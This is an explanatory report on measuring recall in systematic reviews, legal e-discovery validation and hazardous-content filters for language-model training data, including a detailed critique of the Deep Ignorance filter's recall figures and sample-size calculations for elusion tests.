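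*An alternative to the hand searching gold standard* (2006) tested three filters for finding clinical trials in MEDLINE, a large medical database, against the 2,014 trials that 105 existing reviews had included. MEDLINE contained 1,456 of these trials, and the filters retrieved 98%, 94% and 91% of those. The other 558 were not in MEDLINE, so even the best filter found only 71% of all 2,014. The 98% figure applies only to trials in MEDLINE, just as a recall estimate for a legal collection that leaves out backup tapes applies only to the documents in that collection.

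High average recall can also hide poor results in individual reviews. The filter with 91% relative recall missed at least one trial in 48 of the 105 reviews, and in one review it missed 23. *Optimal database combinations for literature searches in systematic reviews* (2017) found a similar problem in searches that combined MEDLINE, Embase and Google Scholar. This combination found 96% of the included references across all the reviews examined, but any single review had a 33% chance of missing more than 5% of its included references.

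The studies people already know about tend to be the easier ones to find, so a benchmark set is not a random sample of the relevant studies. If it were, a search that returned all 29 studies in a benchmark would have a recall of at least 90% with 95% confidence, by the same formula that applies to a certification rule. But earlier reviewers may have missed the same obscure studies that the new search misses, in which case relative recall will be too high. It will also be too high if the team chose its keywords by looking at the benchmark studies. A developer who tested a filter on well-known hazardous papers would face both problems.

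Reviewers can find some of the missing studies by checking the reference lists of the studies they have included, and may also look for later papers that cite them. *Improving search efficiency for systematic reviews of diagnostic test accuracy* describes checking whether the reference lists of the studies found in two databases would have led reviewers to the rest. Following citations works when researchers in a field cite each other, but it can't find an isolated study that nobody has cited.

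In *Modular literature review*, the reviewers checked their work with 29 additional searches, which produced 25 records. Fifteen of these were ineligible, two were already in the review, and four appeared in the reference lists of studies the team had found. The team would probably have missed the remaining four without this check. The original search had returned one of them, but a screener had wrongly rejected it, and two others had abstracts that left out information the team was looking for. The reviewers reasonably concluded that their coverage was adequate, but another set of searches with similar keywords would probably overlook similar studies.

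### Estimating the total from two searches

Reviewers can use capture-recapture to estimate how many studies are still missing. Ecologists developed the method to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked. Epidemiologists use the same idea to estimate how many cases of a disease are missing from their registers, as *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains.

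Suppose that two searches find 80 and 60 relevant studies, with 48 in common. The second search found 48 of the first search's 80 studies, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all relevant studies, its 60 studies imply a total of 100:

$$\text{estimated total} = \frac{80 \times 60}{48} = 100$$

Together the searches found 80 + 60 − 48 = 92 different studies, so about eight are missing and combined recall is about 92%. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* uses a slightly adjusted version called Chapman's formula, which adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result. For these searches, it gives an estimated total of 99.8 studies. With the usual variance formula, the 95% interval runs from about 92 to 108, so anywhere from none to about 16 studies could be missing.

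This interval assumes that the searches are independent, meaning that a study found by one search is no more likely than any other study to be found by the second. Real searches usually break this assumption, because a study with a clear title and abstract is easy for both to find.

Suppose there are really 120 relevant studies, 60 with clear abstracts and 60 with vague ones. The first search finds 56 of the clear studies and 24 of the vague ones, and the second finds 45 and 15. Even if the searches are independent within each group, both will find about 56 × 45/60 = 42 of the same clear studies and 24 × 15/60 = 6 of the same vague ones. The searches again find 80 and 60 studies, with 48 in common, so the estimated total is still 100. But 28 studies are missing instead of eight, and combined recall is 77% instead of 92%.

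Two searches are positively dependent if studies found by one are more likely to be found by the other. This makes the overlap too large, the estimated total too low and recall too high. In the extreme case, neither search can find some studies, and those studies don't affect the estimate at all. Negative dependence, which can occur when the databases cover different journals, makes the overlap too small, the estimated total too high and recall too low. Positive dependence is more dangerous for a developer, and two hazard filters trained on similar examples would probably have it.

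With three or more searches, statisticians can include some kinds of dependence in their model, but the estimate then depends on the model they choose. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes how Rücker and colleagues applied two models to each of two systematic reviews. For the first review, they estimated 82 missing articles with a model selected by hand and 127 with an automated method. For the second, the estimates were 140 and 188. In three of the four cases, the 95% interval around one estimate excluded the other, so the choice of model added uncertainty that the intervals didn't reflect.

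Reviewers can also use capture-recapture to decide when to stop screening. Bron and colleagues combine several classifiers with Chao's estimator, a capture-recapture method, to estimate how many relevant records a collection contains. They report good results on several datasets. But their estimate covers only the records in the collection, so it can't make up for a search that missed relevant studies.

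### Stopping when the conclusion is clear

A doctor who reads a systematic review may only need to know whether a test is accurate enough to use. Fletcher and Stevenson's stopping rules are met once there is enough evidence to decide this. They assessed a diagnostic test by its sensitivity, the share of people with the disease that it detects, and its false positive rate, the share of healthy people it wrongly flags. They treated sensitivity as acceptable above 75% and the false positive rate as acceptable below 10%.

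Under the confidence boundary rule, the team updates its estimate each time it finds a relevant study and stops when the whole 95% confidence interval lies on one side of the threshold. Harmonic shrinkage is a simpler rule that doesn't use the interval. The team stops when every estimate so far is on the same side of the threshold by a margin that shrinks as studies accumulate.

Fletcher and Stevenson tried both rules on 135 outcomes from medical reviews, each with at least five usable studies. An outcome here means the accuracy of one test in one application, such as a particular age group. For each outcome, they checked whether the conclusion at the stopping point matched the conclusion from all the studies. The table compares their rules with a version of the knee rule that stops when the ratio of the slopes reaches 2, and with stopping at 70% recall, which is possible only in a simulation.

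| Stopping rule | Measure | Same conclusion | Documents left unread | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence boundary | False positive rate | 97% | 85% | 31% |
| Confidence boundary | Sensitivity | 93% | 74% | 42% |
| Harmonic shrinkage | False positive rate | 89% | 96% | 18% |
| Harmonic shrinkage | Sensitivity | 81% | 93% | 18% |
| Knee rule | False positive rate | 99% | 75% | 91% |
| Knee rule | Sensitivity | 98% | 75% | 91% |
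| 70% recall | False positive rate | 96% | 90% | 75% |
| 70% recall | Sensitivity | 89% | 90% | 75% |

With the confidence boundary rule, the conclusion usually held even though the team had found fewer than half of the relevant studies. The conclusion changed for about 4 of the 135 outcomes on false positive rate and 10 on sensitivity. But the rule saved clearly more reading than the knee rule only for the false positive rate. For sensitivity, both rules left about three-quarters of the documents unread, and the knee rule gave the right conclusion more often.

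The last two rows show the effect of missing studies when a team stops without looking at the results. Missing about a quarter of the relevant studies changed the conclusion for 4% of outcomes on false positive rate and 11% on sensitivity. These figures may understate the effect on a meta-analysis, because a conclusion counts as unchanged if the estimate stays on the same side of the threshold. For example, a drop in a test's estimated sensitivity from 95% to 76% would not count as a changed conclusion.

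Earlier research is also mixed. Fletcher and Stevenson cite a 2019 study by Norman and colleagues as evidence that a conclusion can be clear before reviewers have examined every relevant document. *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* (Marshall, Marshall and colleagues, 2019) concludes that shortcuts such as searching only PubMed, a free medical database, may change a review's results. The simulation assumed that reviewers would find any study that PubMed contained, so it did not account for studies missed because of badly chosen keywords.

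Fletcher and Stevenson's comparison has a similar limit. Their "full evidence" consists of studies that the original reviewers had found and whose data could be extracted. If the original search missed a study that would have reversed the conclusion, that study is absent from both sides of the comparison, and the conclusion appears to hold.

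## What recall have courts and agencies accepted?

No US court appears to have set a recall figure that every document review must reach. Ahmadia and colleagues complain that federal judges have rarely explained in general terms what successful discovery looks like, leaving lawyers with no standard for measuring their efforts. Three of the five authors work for Relativity, which sells review software, but the orders they cite support the complaint. In 2024, the court handling sexual assault claims by Uber passengers required disclosure of recall and prevalence but declined to specify a percentage for either. The same year, a court ordered the parties in a case about teenagers' addiction to social media to take "reasonable steps" to validate their reviews, without saying what those steps were.

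Courts have had to decide whether particular reviews were good enough, and several of the cases include recall figures between 60% and 80%. These figures are hard to compare because they come from different people and measure different stages of a review.

### A reasonable search at a proportionate cost

Under Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a response to a request for documents certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, the response complies with the rules. If the other side complains, the judge considers whether the search was reasonable, and a search can be reasonable even if it missed some documents.

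Rule 26(b)(1) limits discovery to material that is relevant and "proportional to the needs of the case". The judge weighs the importance of the issues, the amount of money in dispute, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the documents would help resolve the issues, and whether the burden or expense outweighs the likely benefit.

In *Lawson v. Spirit AeroSystems*, a 2020 Kansas case that Ahmadia and colleagues cite, handling 322,524 documents from start to finish cost $791,700, or about $2.45 each. At that price, the team in the running example would pay about $7 per relevant document in the first 20,000 it read and about $196 per relevant document in the next 80,000. If it then read the remaining 900,000 in random order, each relevant document would cost about $1,100. That might be worth paying in a dispute over $1 billion but not in one over $50,000. Two parties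 could therefore stop at very different levels of recall and both comply with the rules.

John Facciola, a retired federal magistrate judge, defends this approach in his foreword to The Future Society and IEEE's *Model Protocol for Electronically Stored Information (ESI)* (2023), a set of terms that parties can adapt for their own cases. He writes that a perfect search is impossible and that insisting on one would bankrupt litigants.

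Judges usually let the producing party choose its own search method. In *Livingston v. City of Chicago* (2020), the court agreed that the city was best placed to decide how to search its own emails. But the party must be able to show that its method worked. In *Victor Stanley v. Creative Pipe* (2008), a dispute about keyword search, Judge Paul Grimm wrote that a party should test its chosen method and be ready to explain it to the court.

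### The first decisions on technology-assisted review

*Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012) was the first federal opinion to approve TAR, according to *Continuous Active Learning for TAR* (Grossman and Cormack, 2016). To control costs, the defendants wanted to review only the 40,000 highest-ranked documents. Judge Andrew Peck refused to fix that number in advance because the right cutoff would depend on the results.

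Two months later, a Virginia state judge allowed TAR in *Global Aerospace v. Landow*. The defendants had proposed a recall target of 75%. The judge didn't include this figure in his order, and he left the other parties free to argue later that the production was incomplete.

In 2013, the judge in a case about Biomet's hip implants accepted a review with much lower recall. Biomet had used keywords to shrink the collection before it applied TAR. Grossman and Cormack report that the keyword search found only about 60% of the relevant documents, yet the judge concluded that Biomet had missed "a comparatively modest number". End-to-end recall must have been lower still. It would have been 48% if the classifier and the reviewers together found 80% of the relevant documents that contained the keywords. The decision shows that a court may accept low recall, but Grossman and Cormack think the judge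 confused the recall of the keyword search with that of the whole review.

Peck noted in *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015) that the choice of the first training documents matters much less in continuous active learning than in other forms of TAR. This weakened a common argument for making a party disclose its training documents. A later order in the same case set up a validation protocol to determine whether each side's production was adequate.

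The English High Court approved technology-assisted review (TAR) in *Pyrrho Investments v. MWB Property* (2016), after the parties agreed to use it. English law requires a reasonable and proportionate search, and the court didn't require a particular level of recall. Irish and Australian courts approved TAR at around the same time.

### The *Broiler Chicken* protocol

One of the most detailed validation orders comes from *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (Gilbert, 2018), in which buyers accused US chicken producers of conspiring to keep prices high. The case involved three proposed classes of plaintiffs, nearly 30 defendants and almost a decade of conduct, according to ACEDS's *TAR Protocol Rules the Roost In re Broiler Chicken*. Magistrate Judge Jeffrey Gilbert appointed Grossman special master in October 2017 to resolve disputes about electronic documents, and she signed the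 search order in January 2018.

Once a party believes it has found substantially all the relevant documents, it must validate its review as follows:

1. The party divides the collection into documents that it identified as relevant, documents that reviewers read and rejected, and documents that TAR excluded from human review.
2. It draws random samples of 500, 500 and 2,000 documents from these groups. If it didn't use TAR, it takes 500 of the documents identified as relevant and 2,500 of the rejected ones.
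3. It mixes the 3,000 documents together and removes any sign of where they came from or how anyone labelled them.
4. A lawyer who knows the case labels every document in the sample.
5. The party estimates recall by the stratified method described earlier, scaling up the result from each sample to the size of its group.
6. It gives its opponents and the special master the estimate, a table of the lawyer's decisions, and copies of any relevant documents that it had missed, apart from legally privileged ones.
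7. The two sides discuss whether the review is substantially complete. If they can't agree, the special master decides, and either side can appeal to the judge.

The order describes a recall estimate of about 70% to 80% as "consistent with" an adequate review. A review may be adequate below this range, or inadequate within or above it. The parties also have to consider how many relevant documents the review missed and whether any of them are new or important. The reviewing party must continue its review if the documents it rejected or never read contain a substantial number of relevant ones that are neither marginal nor duplicates.

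It makes sense not to treat the range as a pass mark, because a sample of this size can't measure recall accurately when relevant documents are rare. The earlier stratified example followed this protocol and gave a recall estimate of 73%, based partly on finding 4 relevant documents in a sample of 2,000 unread ones. By the exact binomial method, finding 4 is consistent with about 490 to 4,600 relevant documents among the 900,000 unread. Even if the other two groups' estimates were exactly right, recall could be anywhere from 57% to 84%.

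The lawyer who labels the sample works for the producing party and may have taken part in the original review. Hiding the origin of the documents reduces the risk of bias. To inflate the recall estimate, the lawyer would have to reject relevant documents that the review had missed while accepting those it had found, without knowing which are which. But opponents receive only the missed documents that the lawyer judged relevant, so they can't check whether the lawyer wrongly rejected others.

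The recall figure also leaves out any relevant documents excluded by the party's keywords and other filters, because the protocol assumes that the filtered collection is complete. The order reduces this risk by letting the requesting side ask for some people's emails to go into the TAR process without keyword filtering and propose additional keywords a few months later.

A Pennsylvania federal court ordered an estimate of end-to-end recall, which also accounts for relevant documents lost to keyword filtering, in *In re Diisocyanates Antitrust Litigation* (2021). Other courts have asked for less. Ahmadia and colleagues cite decisions from 2018 and 2023 in which courts described elusion tests as a way to validate a production, although these tests can't detect relevant documents that reviewers read and rejected.

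### High recall with low precision

A production can also cause trouble by including too many irrelevant documents. In *In re Domestic Airline Travel Antitrust Litigation* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2018), passengers suing several airlines over an alleged illegal conspiracy had agreed with one defendant, United, that its TAR process would achieve an estimated recall of at least 75%. United also agreed to aim higher if it could do so with reasonable precision and effort.

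On April 27, 2018, one business day before the deadline to produce the documents, United reported a recall of 85% and a precision of 58%, based on its control set. It also provided the results of a separate validation sample, from which the plaintiffs calculated a recall of 97.4% and a precision of 16.7%. The two sides tried until late July to explain the difference. United then admitted that it had reported the control set figures incorrectly and that the correct ones matched the validation sample.

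United had therefore easily exceeded the agreed minimum recall, and the dispute was about precision. Only about 600,000 of the 3.5 million documents it handed over were relevant, so the plaintiffs had to search through 2.9 million irrelevant ones. If the figures United first reported had been correct, it would have handed over about 880,000 documents and missed about 90,000 relevant ones, instead of the about 16,000 it missed.

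The plaintiffs said that 70 lawyers were already reading the material and could not finish in time. Delta, another defendant, assumed in its estimate of the work that reviewers would read three documents a minute, at least seven times as fast as the TREC reviewers. Grossman gave evidence for the plaintiffs that this was unreasonable. United's experts included David Lewis, the lead author of the paper on certification rules.

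United argued that the plaintiffs had always wanted high recall and "got what they bargained for". Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly replied that the agreement also mentioned a reasonable level of precision. She didn't rule on whether 16.7% precision was reasonable, because she only had to decide whether the plaintiffs had good reason to ask for more time. She extended the deadlines by six months. The case doesn't establish a minimum for either recall or precision.

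A developer can also raise recall by lowering a filter's cutoff, but this reduces precision. United's irrelevant documents mostly burdened its opponents, whereas a developer would lose harmless text from its own training data.

### Productions that nobody checks for relevance

The US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission demand large numbers of documents, in what are called second requests, when they investigate mergers. Grossman and Cormack give second requests as an example of when a company may hand over the documents a classifier selects without reading them first.

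The Justice Department published a model agreement for TAR in 2018. Under its terms, no human checks relevance in the second phase, so reviewers cannot lower recall by wrongly rejecting relevant documents that the classifier selected. This makes the recall figure easier to interpret. The disadvantage is that the agency also receives every irrelevant document the classifier selected by mistake.

A developer whose filter removes documents without human review can likewise use the classifier's recall as the recall of the whole process, provided no documents were lost before the classifier ran.

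### Who chose the numbers?

The recall figures in these cases have different origins:

| Case or document | Recall | What it measures | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Global Aerospace* (2012) | 75% | TAR process | The defendants proposed it, and the judge left it out of his order |
| *Biomet* (2013) | About 60% | Keyword search | An estimate made after the search, which the judge accepted |
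| *Broiler Chicken* (2018) | 70% to 80% | Review after keyword filtering | A court order, as a guide only |
| *Airline Travel* (2018) | At least 75% | TAR process | The parties negotiated it |
| Model Protocol (2023) | 75% | Review after keyword filtering | Experts proposed it for future agreements |

No judge made any of these figures the threshold for an adequate review. Only the *Broiler Chicken* range appears in a court order, and the parties in that case could find a review adequate with recall below the range or inadequate with recall above it.

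Grossman and Cormack argue that the popularity of 70% recall rests on a misunderstanding. Competent reviewers disagree so often that even a good review will have an estimated recall of only about 70% when an independent reviewer checks it. They say lawyers have turned this observation into a rule, which requesting parties use to demand unrealistic results and producing parties use to excuse incomplete ones.

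In their example, a party takes a finished review and changes 30% of the "relevant" labels to "irrelevant". The altered version has a recall of 70% when measured against the original labels, but would have a recall of at most 49% when measured by an independent reviewer. A regulator who asked a developer for "70% recall" would similarly need to specify who labels the sample and what that person knows about the filter's decisions.

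The Future Society, a nonprofit, and IEEE, an engineering association, recommend that courts treat an estimated recall of 75% or more as evidence of a reasonably complete review. Under their protocol, a lawyer labels a blind sample of 400 documents that the review selected and 3,400 that it did not. If the party first filtered the documents by keyword, it tests the filter separately on 400 documents that the filter kept and 6,000 that it excluded. The estimated number of relevant documents excluded should be at most 10% of the number of relevant documents kept, which implies a keyword recall of at least 91%. A review that barely met both limits would have an overall recall of about 68%.

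The protocol also requires someone to read every missed relevant document in the sample and consider whether it could help decide the case and whether it contains information that the selected documents lack. If a document meets both conditions, the review may need further work, even if estimated recall is above 75%. A party that used keywords must then change them or stop using them.

This is a useful check on documents that happen to be in the sample, but it will rarely detect a handful of very important ones. If 10 such documents remained among 900,000 that the review didn't select, a random sample of 3,400 would have about a 4% chance of including any of them.

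### Reviews by generative AI

Some lawyers now use language models to decide whether each document is relevant. Ahmadia and colleagues describe this as TAR with a new classification engine. They advise lawyers to defend such a review by validating the results and documenting the process, much as they would with older tools.

They also quote a 2025 magazine article by Lea Malani Bays, which says early studies suggest that generative AI can identify over 95% of relevant documents. A party couldn't rely on that figure to show that it had searched its own files properly. The Future Society and IEEE argue that testing is still necessary despite the excitement about language models, and that it should include a test of the results in the case at hand.

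Rules 26(g) and 26(b)(1) don't distinguish between tools. The *Broiler Chicken* protocol applies to manual reviews as well as TAR, and it would need little adaptation for a language model. Documents that the model rejected and no human read would belong in the group from which the party samples 2,000. The protocol also requires a lawyer to label the sample, so the party couldn't use the model to check the model's own decisions. Courts still define validation protocols case by case, as a federal court in New Jersey did in April 2025 in litigation over insulin prices.

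### Why courts can tolerate missed documents

Proportionality explains why a court may let a party stop before it has found everything. Stopping early is acceptable partly because a missed document often does little harm. Several people may have copies of the same email, later replies may quote it, and other documents may prove the same fact. Grossman and Cormack therefore advise lawyers to consider how many documents were missed and whether those documents are novel or important.

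The other side can also obtain the information in other ways. It can question witnesses under oath, ask its opponent to admit particular facts and request documents from third parties. An email it receives may mention one that its opponent did not hand over. If validation uncovers missed documents, the lawyers running the review can add them to the classifier's training data and resume.

Discovery rules also discourage the producing party from searching carelessly or hiding what it later finds. Under Rule 26(e), it must supplement its response if it learns that the response was incomplete in an important way and the other side doesn't already have the information. Under Rule 26(g), a lawyer who certifies a response without making a reasonable inquiry risks sanctions. Neither rule can recover a document that nobody knows about.

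A developer has fewer ways to limit the harm from a missed document. If someone discovers a hazardous text after training, the developer has to retrain the model or try to make it unlearn the text.

In legal review, missing an email does less harm when duplicates exist, and the Model Protocol would treat a missed copy as unimportant because it adds no new information. A developer can't apply that test to a forget set. Duplicates make the set harder to complete, since one remaining copy of a dangerous procedure may be enough for a model to learn it.

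## How complete are today's hazardous-content filters, and could sampling check them?

In *Broiler Chicken*, each party had to read a random sample of the documents that its review had left out. A developer who filters hazardous text from a training corpus could similarly read a random sample of the text that the filter left in. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) describe one such filter in detail in *Deep Ignorance*. They report a recall of about 98% for its first stage, but they measured this on a set of labelled examples and did not sample the text that the filter left in.

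### The Deep Ignorance filter

The filter targets proxy knowledge, which is less dangerous knowledge that researchers test in place of the hazardous knowledge itself. Here the proxy is the virology and related biology covered by the WMDP benchmark. The main training corpus contained 409,935,485 documents from an English-language web collection. A shorter final training stage used another 89 million, including many scientific papers.

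The first stage of the filter is a keyword blocklist. The researchers used Llama 3.3 70B, a large language model, to pick out specialist terms from 15,231 scientific papers that WMDP's creators had collected as examples of proxy knowledge. They then used the model to check whether each term was relevant to biological risk, and kept only terms that appeared often enough in these papers relative to general biology papers. The final list had 6,178 terms.

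The blocklist flags any document that contains at least two of the terms. It did not flag 91.58% of the main corpus, and those documents went straight into training. The other 8.42%, about 34.5 million documents, could go on to a second stage. A small classifier trained on 198,184 labelled documents then scores each document in chunks and rejects the whole document if any chunk scores above a cutoff.

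O'Brien and colleagues trained models with several versions of the filter. The strictest skips the classifier and removes everything the blocklist flags. The loosest uses a high cutoff and removes 0.94% of the main corpus, or about 3.85 million documents. They preferred to remove too much rather than too little, and the filter mistakenly removed some harmless documents from the final training stage, including a news story about oil prices during the pandemic and an encyclopedia article about a cancelled basketball tournament.

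### What the 98% covers

The researchers tested the blocklist on documents that they had not used to build it:

| Test documents | Targets | Not targets |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 2,444 | 7,483 |
| Papers rewritten by a language model | 7,338 | 5,401 |
| Web documents labelled by a language model | 1,027 | 6,637 |
| Total | 10,809 | 19,521 |

The blocklist had a recall of 98.02% and a precision of 58.28% on the papers and rewrites. It missed about 194 of 9,782 target documents. When the researchers added the web documents, recall rose to 98.21% and precision fell to 44.02%.

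The higher recall seems to show that the blocklist works at least as well on ordinary web pages as on scientific papers. But the researchers had taken the web documents only from those that the blocklist had already flagged. Recall on this group is therefore 100% by construction, which accounts for the whole increase:

$$\frac{9{,}782 \times 0.9802 + 1{,}027}{10{,}809} = 98.21\%$$

The precision figures fit this explanation. They imply about 6,860 false positives in the first test and 13,500 in the second. The difference is almost exactly the number of harmless web documents, all of which the blocklist flagged.

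The test therefore provides no evidence about how many hazardous web pages the blocklist misses. Even for scientific writing, it is fairly easy, because the test papers came from the same collection as the papers that supplied the keywords. Rewriting papers as articles, lectures and exams varied the style, but the instructions for the articles and lectures required the language model to keep all technical terminology. A keyword filter should therefore find those rewrites almost as easily as the originals. A forum post that explains a procedure in everyday words, or a page in another language, would be a harder test.

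Other researchers have since quoted the figure without these qualifications. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites the filter's 98% recall and 44% precision to show how much harmless text a developer has to give up. If recall on web pages is lower than 98%, the actual trade-off is worse.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure the filter's accuracy on the real training data, because labelling enough of it would be difficult. They infer from the filtered models' poor scores on WMDP that recall was high enough. Those scores are evidence about what the models learned, but they don't measure how many target documents are left in the corpus.

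### The missing elusion test

An elusion test would estimate that number directly. With the strictest version of the filter, the null set is the roughly 375 million documents that the blocklist never flagged. If someone read 3,000 of these at random and found no target documents, elusion would be at most 0.1% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. That still allows about 375,000 missed documents. To show that no more than 1,000 remained, someone would have to read about 1.1 million documents without finding any targets.

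To convert these limits into recall, the developer also needs the number of target documents found. For illustration, this example assumes 3.85 million, the number of documents the loosest filter removes, although some of those are surely harmless. The language model labeled 8,538 of about 75,000 flagged web documents (11.4%) as targets, which suggests a similar total of 3.9 million across all the flagged documents. But it was instructed to count borderline cases as targets, so the true number could be much lower.

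The table shows what a clean sample, one with no target documents, would establish with 95% confidence. Reading times assume 20 documents an hour, as in the earlier examples.

| Clean draws | Missed documents still possible | Recall of at least | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 375,000 | 91% | 150 hours |
| 5,600 | 203,000 | 95% | 280 hours |
| 29,000 | 39,000 | 99% | 1,450 hours |
| 290,000 | 3,900 | 99.9% | 14,500 hours |
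| 1.1 million | 1,000 | 99.97% | 56,000 hours |

A test for 99% recall is feasible, since one person could read the sample in about nine months. A test for 99.9% would take ten times as long and, at an assumed wage of $50 an hour, would cost about $725,000. The compute contract that covered all of the project's pretraining runs was $476,000. Even then, about 3,900 target documents could remain in the corpus after the 99.9% test.

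These sample sizes depend heavily on how common the targets are. Proxy knowledge includes a lot of ordinary virology, and detailed instructions for causing harm are presumably much rarer. If the filter had found only 3,850 target documents, a 99% recall claim would allow about 39 misses. Ruling out more than 39 misses would take about 29 million draws with no targets among them, or 1.45 million hours of reading.

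A good filter could also fail the test. If true recall were 99.5%, a sample of 29,000 documents would have only about a 22% chance of containing no target documents. Even at 99.9%, the chance would be about 74%. A developer could allow for one target document in the sample by planning from the start to read about 46,000 documents, or for two by planning to read about 61,000. Deciding on the larger sample only after finding a target document would bring back the problem of repeated testing.

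False alarms would be a problem here too. Even a rate of one per 10,000 harmless documents would produce about three in a sample of 29,000, so an expert would need to recheck every apparent miss.

A filter that uses both stages needs a further sample. The loosest version removes only 3.85 million of the 34.5 million flagged documents, and the classifier sends the other 31 million back into the training data. Each of these contains at least two blocklist terms, so targets are probably much more common among them than in the rest of the corpus. An elusion test that covered only the documents the blocklist never flagged would miss all the classifier's mistakes. The developer should sample the 31 million separately and add the two estimates.

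Developers often want to compare several cutoffs before choosing one. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give a method for testing a series of increasingly broad filters on one sample, provided the developer specifies the filters before looking at the labels. O'Brien and colleagues' versions form such a series, since a stricter filter removes everything that a looser one removes. A developer could therefore find out how much recall each version gains without labelling a new sample each time.

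For this test, the readers would need a written definition of a target document. The closest existing one is in the instructions O'Brien and colleagues gave the language model, which listed categories of hazardous content and required a match with only one item. The researchers removed the categories from the published version as a precaution. An outside team could obtain the public web collection and the released filtering code, but it would have to write its own definition, so its recall estimate would describe a slightly different set of targets.

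### Testing on a sample of known targets

The developer could also apply the certification rule described earlier by collecting a random sample of target documents and checking whether the filter removes all of them. To show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 95%, the sample must contain 59 target documents. It must contain 299 for 99% recall and 2,995 for 99.9%.

Those numbers look much more manageable than 29,000 or 290,000, and O'Brien and colleagues already had 9,782 labelled targets. But the calculation works only if every target document in the corpus has the same chance of entering the sample. Nobody has a list of all the targets to draw from, and a developer who had one could remove everything on it.

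The developer would instead have to draw documents at random from the whole corpus and read them until enough targets turned up:

| Recall to be shown | Target documents needed | Documents to read if 0.94% are targets | Documents to read if 0.01% are targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 6,300 | 590,000 |
| 99% | 299 | 32,000 | 3 million |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 320,000 | 30 million |

The first prevalence matches the assumed 3.85 million targets. At that prevalence, the method takes slightly more reading than the elusion test, because readers also read documents that the filter removed.

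Collecting targets in an easier way changes what the result means. Documents the filter flagged can't reveal a miss, as the web documents in the test set show. Papers that experts already know about have the same bias as the benchmark studies in a systematic review. Most of the 9,782 labelled papers and rewrites are variations on the same few thousand papers. If the blocklist misses one paper, it may well miss all the rewrites of that paper, so they provide less information than the same number of separate documents.

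The blocklist missed about 2% of its own labelled examples, so it would in any case have failed a 99% test on them. If the same rate held for the whole corpus and the filter had found 3.85 million targets, it would have missed about 78,000 others.

### Removing more text

A developer worried about missed documents could lower the cutoff and remove more. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from training data as a stand-in for dangerous content. They normally used the cutoff with the highest F1 score, but found that even a poor classifier can be highly effective if the developer lowers the cutoff to trade precision for recall and trains with enough computation. In *DETER* (2026), which also targets medical text, filtering removed 20% of the training corpus.

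Removing more text will probably raise recall, but it does little to make recall easier to measure, because the null set stays large. If a developer discarded half of the 410 million documents, 205 million would remain. Showing that no more than 1,000 of those were targets would still take about 610,000 random draws that turned up no targets.

It also matters whether reviewers label whole documents or individual passages. Rathi and Radford point out that unwanted passages often appear inside otherwise harmless documents. Their example is GPT-2, an early language model whose training documents were in English but sometimes quoted a little French. Researchers could still get basic French out of the model. Someone who sorted those documents by their main language would have labelled them all as English and concluded that the filter had missed no French.

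Rathi and Radford solve this by filtering individual tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. This let them remove as much of the unwanted material as a document filter while losing less of the harmless text around it. An elusion test could also use a smaller unit, such as short passages, because a reader is less likely to overlook a dangerous paragraph in a short passage than in a long document. There would be many more passages than documents, so the developer would have to define the targets, the null set and the permitted number of misses in terms of passages.

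### Sampling where misses are likely

Simple random sampling spends almost all of its effort on cooking blogs and sports reports. A developer could instead give documents with high classifier scores a better chance of selection, and correct for this afterwards. If $\pi_i$ is the probability that document $i$ enters the sample, and $y_i$ is 1 if it is a target and 0 otherwise, the estimated number of missed documents is

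$$\hat{M} = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{sample}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. *Sampling Algorithms, from Survey Sampling to Monte Carlo Methods* (2020) proves that it is unbiased, meaning correct on average over many samples. A document with a 1 in 750 chance of selection counts as 750 documents if it is a target.

The developer first needs a score for every document. In O'Brien and colleagues' filter, the classifier scored only the documents that the blocklist had flagged. At the same computation per document, scoring the other 375 million would add about 2.4% to the computation needed to train one of their models. The actual increase would probably be smaller, because documents without blocklist terms are likely to be shorter.

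Suppose the 375 million documents contain 38,000 targets, 30,000 of them among the 3.75 million documents with the highest scores. A simple random sample of 10,000 would contain about one target. If the developer instead drew 5,000 from the high-scoring documents and 5,000 from the rest, the high-scoring sample would contain about 40 targets. This would give a fairly precise estimate of 30,000 missed documents among all the high-scoring ones. The developer could also study the 40 examples to learn what the blocklist was missing and improve it.

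The sample would provide much less information about the other 8,000 targets. They are scattered among about 372 million low-scoring documents, so a sample of 5,000 would have only a 10% chance of including any. Usually the developer would find none and estimate the total at about 30,000. Occasionally the sample would include one, which would count as about 74,000 documents and raise the estimate to 104,000. Over many samples, the rare overestimates would balance the frequent underestimates and the average would be correct, but a developer would have the result of only one sample.

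If the 5,000 documents sampled from the low-scoring group included no targets, the rule of three would put the upper limit on misses in that group at 223,000. A simple random sample of 10,000 with no targets would have put the limit for the entire null set at only 113,000. Score-weighted sampling is therefore better for finding and counting misses that resemble known hazards, but it can be worse for ruling out misses that don't.

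Choosing the sampling probabilities more cleverly can't avoid this trade-off. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's minimum sample size holds however the developer picks the documents, unless the developer makes an assumption about how targets are distributed. For example, if hardly any targets had low scores, the developer could concentrate on high-scoring documents and need far fewer draws. But confirming this would require reading a large random sample of low-scoring documents, which is the work the method was supposed to save.

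The assumption is doubtful for this filter because the classifier's training data included no web documents that the blocklist had not flagged, so its scores for such documents may be unreliable. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021), which uses weighted sampling to evaluate classifiers for rare categories, warns that such classifiers are often poorly calibrated. Poor calibration makes the estimate less precise, because more of the targets are among documents that the sample hardly covers. The estimate remains unbiased because the developer knows the selection probabilities exactly.

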